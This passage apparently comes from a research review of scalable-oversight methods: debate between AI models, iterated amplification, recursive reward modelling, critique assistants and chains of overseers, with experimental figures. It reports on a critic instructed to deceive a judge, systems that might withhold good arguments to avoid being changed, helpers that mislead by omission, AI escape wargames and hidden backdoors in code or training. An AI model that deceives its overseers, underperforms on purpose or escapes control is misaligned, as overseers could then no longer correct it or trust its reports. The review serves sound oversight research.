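Debate beat consultancy in the first three pairings, and the other two differences could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from roughly 7 to 16 points. Where debate helped, the judge approved a wrong answer 7 to 10 points less often. Removing such errors from a training signal is useful because rewarding wrong answers teaches a policy to produce more of them.

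Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at classifying answers than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of taking the critic's word for them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in both of these pairings, the five pairings can't show whether failing just one would prevent the benefit.

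The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but still gained 14 points from debate. A stronger judge may gain less. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the model that had written the arguments, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after debate stayed near 0.84. The benefit of debate shrank to 3.3 points because the judge had less to learn from the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite, adds a maths setting and reports that the judge has to be above a capability threshold.

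Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdicts after a full debate matched its verdicts after the opening alone in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Adding a second, independent consultant didn't reliably help either, so extra argument did not replace a critic. To label answers to problems like these, a developer could collect one answer and one critique and skip the rest of the exchange.

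The result with the weakened judge suggests that long exchanges could still be useful in training. Elasky and colleagues didn't train on the labels, so their experiment can't show whether a debater learns more by having to answer objections.

### The judge's part of the protocol

A debate can fail because of the judge even when both debaters behave as intended, and instructing the judge to check claims doesn't reliably prevent this. In the programming experiments, the judge's original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example, and reject an answer only after finding an input that broke the program. In some debates where both speakers correctly endorsed the answer, the judge made up its own counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overruled them. Removing these instructions raised the 35-billion-parameter judge's score after consultancy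 from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its score after debate.

Developers can train the judge instead, but the judge then has to generalise to new subjects. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, training the debaters on a new kind of task, and checking whether the judge's verdicts become reliable on that task. A judge that had learned only the habits of one set of debaters, or facts about one subject, would fail.

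People also need help to judge well. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, the share choosing the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

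This is tentative support for debate. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which is little more than one standard error with roughly 100 people per experiment. Accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements would also make a noisy training signal. When people read one debate and then answered a question about a related subtopic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the change was not reliable in their statistical test.

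Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but weighted voting didn't significantly help groups of AI judges. In groups of similar AI judges, the only judge to start with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than the only judge to start with the wrong answer was to correct it. Among individual AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

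### Arguments that neither side can check

Careful judges and honest critics still face the obfuscated arguments problem, which Guan and Hou trace to a 2020 analysis by Barnes. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, exactly one of which is flawed. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is flawed. In a recursive debate, it picks one step to dispute, and the debate continues about that step alone. The opponent has to guess, so it picks the flawed step 1% of the time. Otherwise the debate ends on a true step, and the dishonest debater wins.

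One response is to let the judge leave a debate undecided when neither side has made a clear case. Anthropic and New York University researchers included this rule in their debate agenda, which Radhakrishnan quotes. The rule stops the judge from endorsing the false conclusion, but it also leaves some true conclusions unrewarded.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different protocol in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. It works as follows:

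1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something that a person, or a trusted checker, can settle.

In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. That is close to right for each step, so the prover gains little by disputing any one of them. But if errors in the steps are independent, the probability that all 100 steps hold is only about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

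An honest prover with a long, fragile argument would face the same doubt. The theory therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't overturned by small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Many true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find. The theory also assumes that the argument breaks down into claims simple enough for the checker, and that the estimator responds to the prover as well as possible.

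Guan and Hou implemented the protocol by training two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on questions about long passages. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to the verdicts of a stronger model, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning to find the estimator's mistakes. Training failed to produce truthful arguments; instead, the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Even before training, the estimator sometimes broke the protocol by not giving a valid probability, which made its average error look smaller than it was.

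They argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation, and that gradient training may be unable to find the strategy that is best in theory. The experiment doesn't settle this. Training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so at most 20 times. A model that can't reliably state a probability is also a poor test of a theory about optimal play.

### What a debate safety case assumes about training

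A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 in which debate training helps make an AI system honest. Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument needs debate to supply a reward signal developers can trust, and that it also relies on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Current evidence addresses some of these requirements more than others.

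Using debate as a reward signal has the most support. In the maths experiment, the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, but only with word limits and on problems with a definite answer. Debate might supply a worse signal for research plans or policy advice, where a judge can't check a persuasive argument against a known result.

Training has converged when neither player can do better by changing its strategy. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers and critics from nearby points in training against each other. Win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, and the players showed no clear sign of cycling through strategies. But stable win rates may not mean that the players are playing well. The solver's accuracy stalled below the level it reached when training rewarded correct answers, and the researchers don't know why.

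The exploration assumption is that the policy tries the good behaviour often enough for the reward to reinforce it. This may fail if a model rarely asks clarifying questions. Failure is a greater worry in debate, because a system trying to avoid being changed could deliberately hold back good arguments. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was similar to a normal solver's. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it. They left models that had learned to deceive, rather than been told to, for later work.

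## Using the trained behaviour in amplification and recursive reward modelling

A good assistant's habits should carry over more directly to iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling than to debate, because the helpers in these schemes work for the person rather than trying to defeat an opponent. But in both schemes each new system learns from people who relied on the previous one, so a bad habit in one helper can affect every system trained after it.

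### Amplification, step by step

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Call the person $H$ and the current model $X$. The team, made up of the person and several copies of the model, is $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Four processes run side by side:

1. The person takes a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it. A copy of $X$ answers the sub-question. After a fixed number of these, the person writes a final answer.
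2. Another model learns to predict the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. This stand-in for the person works with copies of $X$ to answer many more questions.
4. $X$ learns to give the team's final answers directly, without the sub-questions.

At first $X$ answers at random, so the team does no better than the person alone. Once $X$ has learned to answer easy questions, the person can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and $X$ then learns to answer the harder ones too.

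The 2018 experiment used five small computing tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied, say, 13 times. The team asks where it lands after 6 steps, asks where that item lands after 6 more, and looks up the last step. A program, rather than a person, wrote these splits, supplying 6,000 to 24,000 per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training but used about twice the computation per question.

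The training loop can therefore be stable when every question splits cleanly. No person took part in the experiment, so it did not test whether people can split real questions well.

A helper in this scheme sees its sub-question but may not see the larger question behind it. Suppose the team is comparing two designs for a transit system, an example from the same paper, and the person asks a helper what one design would cost. The helper needs four habits:

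- It should answer the part asked, and not jump to a verdict on which design is better.
- It should ask when the part is unclear, for example whether "cost" includes maintenance.
- It should report doubt, because the person can't otherwise tell an estimate from a guess.
- It should pass on what matters, such as the fact that its figure leaves out the price of land.

In the toy tasks, the helper could not ask anything. Its only way to report doubt was a question mark, which the program returned as the team's answer when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. $X$ learned to copy this too.

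### Recursive reward modelling, step by step

In recursive reward modelling the helper assists with judging, and the learning signal is a reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a sequence of agents $A_1, A_2, \dots$, which developers train as follows:

1. Developers train $A_1$ by ordinary reward modelling, with people judging its outputs without help.
2. $A_1$ helps people to judge the outputs of $A_2$, which does a harder or broader task.
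3. Developers fit a new reward model to these assisted judgements and train $A_2$ against it.
4. $A_2$ helps people to judge $A_3$, and so on.

The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same throughout. Only the source of the choices changes, from a person alone to a person with a helper.

One example in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes days, so helper agents extract the plot, check the grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is narrower than writing the book, and most educated people could judge whether a helper had done it well. The scheme depends on people being able to judge the helpers' work, because the helpers have to be trained too.

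The helper needs the same four habits, but passing on what matters is more important here. If the person and the helpers forget to assess some aspect of the novel, the score won't depend on it, so the new agent may handle that aspect in any way. The 2018 paper suggests that one agent could propose a checklist for the evaluation while another looks for gaps in it. A helper that answers only the questions on the checklist would follow its instructions but fail to report what the checklist leaves out.

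In amplification, a helper's wrong sub-answer can put a wrong answer into the training data, while in recursive reward modelling it can change which of two outputs the person prefers.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning

In step 4 of amplification, the new model can learn from the team in two ways. It can copy the team's answers, which Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Or it can write its own answers and learn from the team's ratings of them. If $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer that the model $\pi$ wrote, and $R(a)$ the team's rating, the simplest reinforcement learning method changes the model in the direction

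$$\big(R(a) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid q)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, usually the average rating to expect. As in GRPO, answers that beat the average become more likely.

William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning makes little difference in principle, because with unlimited computation both end at the answer the team rates highest. Two readers disagreed with his account of imitation. Wei Dai pointed out that a team might search only briefly for an answer, perhaps for safety, and that imitation should reproduce that answer even if the team would have rated another higher. Rohin Shah agreed, and said that both methods in the post looked like reinforcement learning to him. For imitation, he would train the model on the team's answers to many questions.

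Shah also wondered why anyone would need reinforcement learning here, since its main difficulty is working out which of many actions earned a later reward, and in amplification the team rates each answer straight away. Paul Christiano replied that reinforcement learning was the method he usually had in mind for this step. A model writes its answer one word at a time and gets a rating only at the end, so it still has to work out which words helped. He added that if the person can talk with an assistant while rating, the problem becomes general reinforcement learning. Shah asked whether that was recursive reward modelling. Nobody answered in the thread, but Christiano's description fits recursive reward modelling.

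William_S expected a model to learn faster by imitation when the demonstrations are good, since it doesn't have to discover good answers by trial, and he expected imitation to produce fewer surprises. He expected reinforcement learning to do better when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce. Suppose the team writes a ten-step proof and the new model is too weak to copy it reliably. Imitation may teach the model to write a similar proof with one step garbled. Reinforcement learning from ratings would instead reward a simpler argument that the model can get right.

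A model trained on ratings may find an answer that the team wrongly rates highly. Dai asked whether long training wouldn't eventually find such an answer and make it common. He suggested sampling from the better-rated answers instead of maximising the rating (quantilisation). William_S agreed that this was a danger but thought imitation had it too, because a team that searches for a highly rated answer can fool itself in the same way. He hoped the team could spend more effort on each rating as the search went on. Nobody in the thread claimed to know how to make the ratings robust.

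Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes to use both signals. Two copies of the amplified team debate a question, and the amplified person decides after each argument whether to stop and, at the end, who was more helpful. The model then learns to match the team's answers and also to win. One way to combine the two aims is a weighted sum to be minimised:

$$\mathcal{L} = d\big(M(q), \mathrm{Amp}(M)(q)\big) - \lambda\, R_{\text{debate}}$$

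Here $d$ measures how far the model's answer is from the team's, and $\lambda$ sets how much winning counts. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, only imitation remains. The proposal also includes a penalty for catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger hoped that the debate reward would draw out arguments the person wouldn't have thought of, and would encourage each side to inspect the other for deception.

A commenter objected that the case for debate assumes both players play optimally against each other, but here a person stands between each model and its moves. He gave the example of advising a rock-paper-scissors player who, when told to play paper, plays rock a third of the time. The best adviser recommends paper half the time, scissors a third and rock a sixth, so that the person plays each move equally often. A model's best strategy therefore depends on the person's quirks, and the usual argument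 that honest play wins may not apply. Hubinger replied that he wasn't very worried, because he mostly wanted the process to end up as amplification. The debate reward may also wear down cooperative habits, as it did for the critic that Kenton and colleagues had instructed to be an honest broker.

### What helpers have learned so far

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built the clearest example of reward modelling in such a chain. A program cut a book into passages, a version of GPT-3 summarised each one, and the same model then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. The model was trained first to imitate people's summaries and then by reward modelling. People judging a higher-level summary read the summaries below it instead of the book, which made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper.

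The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in its training data. People who had read the books rated over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and over 15% of them 5 out of 7. On average, the summaries were far worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

The experiment also compared imitation with reward modelling for the same number of labels, on the task of summarising single passages:

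| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons, against 10,000 examples | About equal |
| 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons, against 20,000 examples | Reward modelling clearly better |

Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. This supports using imitation until the model is reasonably good and reward modelling after that.

The helpers learned to answer the part asked and to pass on what matters, but only what matters within their own text. Labellers judged each summary against the text it came from, and the reward for a passage summary didn't depend on whether it helped the higher-level summary built from it. A minor detail that later solves a mystery therefore earned no more reward than any other minor detail. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which couldn't see the wider scene,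 reported a marriage proposal. A helper that could ask about the scene might have avoided the mistake. Scoring a passage summary by its effect on the final summary would be equivalent to scoring a clarifying question by how the conversation ends.

An assistant can also help an overseer by pointing out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human critics, without reinforcement learning. Labellers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without, and took little extra time. About the same share of their criticisms were judged valid (71% against 73%), so the labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model offered.

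The model estimated how likely each criticism was to be helpful, which is a way of reporting doubt. The researchers trained it to do this with supervised learning on people's yes-or-no labels.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested an assistant trained with reward modelling to be helpful in conversation. People used it to answer multiple-choice questions that neither they nor the model could answer reliably. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories of about 5,000 words, which people had five minutes each to answer.

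| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The participants had to work out how to use the assistant. Some asked about each answer option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so that one reply couldn't influence the next. Others asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story. They complained that the assistant gave in too easily when they were wrong.

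The assistant also stated false claims confidently, and people without the background to check them sometimes believed them. Participants' confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. Training for helpfulness evidently hadn't taught the assistant to express uncertainty well. The sample was small, with four people and 100 questions per condition for each task, after the researchers removed one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't.

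Together with the earlier work on clarifying questions, these experiments give an uneven picture:

| Habit | Taught with a reward model | Taught in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the part asked | Yes, for book passages (Wu and colleagues) and questions in conversation (Bowman and colleagues) | Imitation, in the 2018 toy tasks |
| Ask when it is unclear | Weakly, from scores for single replies (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulated users and checks of the final answer (CollabLLM, PIR) |
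| Report doubt | Not reliably | Imitation of a fixed rule in the toy tasks; supervised labels (Saunders and colleagues) |
| Pass on what matters | Yes, but judged only against the passage (Wu and colleagues) | Imitation of human critics (Saunders and colleagues) |

None of the helpers in the amplification, book-summary or critique experiments could ask the person a question, so these experiments did not test question-asking, the behaviour that the 2022 proposal suggested using for bootstrapping.

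### Ten sub-answers

The bootstrapping argument works like mathematical induction. People can supervise the first system. If a person with a trustworthy helper can supervise a slightly stronger system, and training makes that system trustworthy too, then each generation can help people supervise the next. The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling makes this comparison on the condition that errors don't grow from one generation to the next, and it leaves open whether that condition holds.

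Suppose a question needs ten sub-answers, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and all ten must be right, the final answer is right $0.95^{10}$ of the time, or about 60%. If the next model copies the team perfectly and then supplies the ten sub-answers for a harder question, that answer is right only about 0.6% of the time.

Checking can change this. Let $p$ be the probability that a sub-answer is right and $c$ the share of wrong ones that a checker catches. The helper tries again whenever the checker rejects an answer, and the checker never rejects a right one. The final answer is then right with probability

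$$p' = \left(\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}\right)^{10}$$

A checker that catches 80% of the errors raises the result from 60% to 90%. If its catch rate were the 27% that unaided labellers achieved on hidden flaws, the result would be 69%, and at the 45% they reached with help it would be 75%. Over several generations the differences become very large:

| Generation | No checking | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 95% |
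|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Second | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Third | 0.6% | 80% | 99% |
| Fourth | about 0% | 62% | 99% |

When errors are rare and each question has ten sub-answers, each generation multiplies the error rate by roughly $10(1-c)$, where $c$ is the fraction of errors the checker catches. Errors therefore build up unless the checker catches at least nine in ten. With $n$ sub-answers the threshold is $1 - 1/n$, so a question that splits into three parts needs a checker that catches at least two thirds of the errors. Each generation also adds new errors, because a trained model never copies its team perfectly. If checking halves the inherited error rate and training adds 1 percentage point each generation, the rate settles at about 2%.

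The retries help only if a helper that got something wrong may get it right next time. If it always makes the same mistake, the check is still useful as long as the team can say that it doesn't know. With a checker that catches 80% of errors and no retries, the team answers 66% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. Reporting doubt is especially important in a chain because it keeps the next generation from learning errors that the check caught.

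Asking several copies of the model gives less protection against errors than it seems to. If the copies' errors are independent, a majority vote among three raises the accuracy of each sub-answer from 95% to 99.3%, and that of the final answer from 60% to 93%. But copies of one model tend to share its misconceptions. If all three always fail on the same questions, the final answer's accuracy stays at 60%.

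The toy tasks included some checking. To find the next step on a shortest path, the program could ask a helper for two suggestions, check that each was possible, and ask which left the shorter distance to go. Accuracy still fell a little with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depends on several from the level below. The book summaries had no comparable check between levels, and whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than any single step.

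A single mistake matters less in many real questions than in the ten-part example. A mistake in one of ten considerations about a transit system might not change which design is better. Christiano and his co-authors also point out that the team doesn't have to be efficient. It only has to be somewhat better than one model, and the next model can learn from the difference.

Recursive reward modelling has a further protection against random mistakes. If a person with a helper picks the better of two outputs 80% of the time, the reward model learns to score that output higher by $\ln 4$, about 1.4. Given enough comparisons, it can rank the outputs correctly even though one verdict in five was wrong. This doesn't protect against systematic mistakes. If the helper always overlooks the same kind of flaw, the reward model learns not to penalise it, and training can then exploit the flaw, which is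 a form of overoptimisation.

### Chains of overseers

A chain of overseers needs enough links that each overseer can manage the next system, but every link is another chance to fail. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) worked out how to balance the two. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to escape its control, and rate both sides with Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

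In the simplest version, a player's skill at the game rises point for point with its general capability. Let $g$ be the capability gap between the first overseer and the final system, $a$ the overseer's advantage against a system of equal capability, and $n$ the number of equal links. The chance that the whole chain holds is

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

Take a gap of 800 points and an overseer's advantage of 400:

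| Links | Chance that each holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four links work best here, and twenty work no better than one. If the overseer has no advantage over a system as capable as itself, adding links doesn't help. Bootstrapping therefore needs a task that is easier for the overseer than for the system it oversees.

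Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games and measured how skill rose with general capability, using ratings from a public site where people vote between chatbots. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of links, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Overseer's job | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden saboteur among the players | 13.5% |
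| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

A judge who picks at random is right half the time, so the debate figure is hardly better than the figures for the other three games. In debate, judges improved with general capability and debaters didn't, which is encouraging. In the code game, attackers gained more from capability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

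These estimates are rough. The researchers prompted the models to misbehave rather than training them to, the models are now old, and the calculation treats the links as independent. If failures are correlated, for example because each generation inherits a blind spot, the real odds could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won, but catching a system that tries to escape is very different from training one that a person can rely on as the next helper.

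### The optimists' reply, and helpers that mislead

Jan Leike, who worked on both the recursive reward modelling proposal and the critique experiment, gives the best-known case for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that judging work is usually easier than producing it. The chain needs this advantage, which he notes the imitation version of amplification does not use. One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, and two committees still agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

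Leike thinks the chain only has to continue until it reaches a system that can do useful AI safety research under close supervision and with little freedom to act. People can then use that research to supervise later systems. He also wants people to check each helper's job separately before they judge the harder work with the helpers' assistance, so that every verdict can be traced back to human judgement. If a system can't give evidence for a claim, people should reject the claim, even if it may be true. He accepts that this could be expensive.

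His argument applies best to honest mistakes. He concedes that work may be much harder to judge when it is designed to deceive, and also harder when people can't test it in the real world. For example, running code to check for a trap could set off the trap.

A helper can follow every rule of its protocol and still mislead, for example by answering exactly the part asked, in the right format, while leaving out a fact that would change the verdict. Training on human judgements can produce such a helper unintentionally, because it can favour seeming useful over being accurate, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Clarifying questions may add to the problem, since the people in Zheng and colleagues' study became less careful after answering them.

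If one sub-answer in a hundred is misleading in a way that the checker never notices, almost 10% of ten-part answers will contain at least one such sub-answer, however well the checker catches honest mistakes. The next generation then learns from these answers.

There is some evidence that models leave out things they could have reported. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose the best of several summaries in two ways, once by its yes-or-no judgement of whether each contained a flaw, and once by the flaws it could describe and a person confirmed. The yes-or-no judgement worked better, and larger models didn't close the gap. The model apparently had information about flaws that didn't appear in its criticisms. This needn't be deception, because a flaw can be easier to detect than to describe. Leike calls the gap surprisingly small and says that later attempts to produce a clean example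 failed, but he also worries that the gap doesn't shrink with model size.

Misleading results can also come from helpers that each do their part properly. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, give the example of booking a dinner. One part of a program asks a guest for their favourite restaurants, another finds a restaurant that suits everyone, and a third makes a booking. Each part is harmless, but a program that calls the third for every restaurant on every guest's list makes dozens of unwanted bookings. They propose, but haven't tested, training a planner to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI system can judge. They would also restrict how the planner can recombine the parts, because approving each part doesn't otherwise ensure that the whole plan is acceptable.

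Planting known errors, suggested earlier as a test for careless users, can test helpers too. Leike recommends a version in which testers deliberately make an answer better or worse and see whether assisted people can tell. This measures what the helper contributes to the verdict, which checking the protocol's format can't do. It works only for flaws that testers know how to plant. Leike's example of one they might miss is a backdoor that an AI system hides in a new model by controlling the random numbers used to train it.
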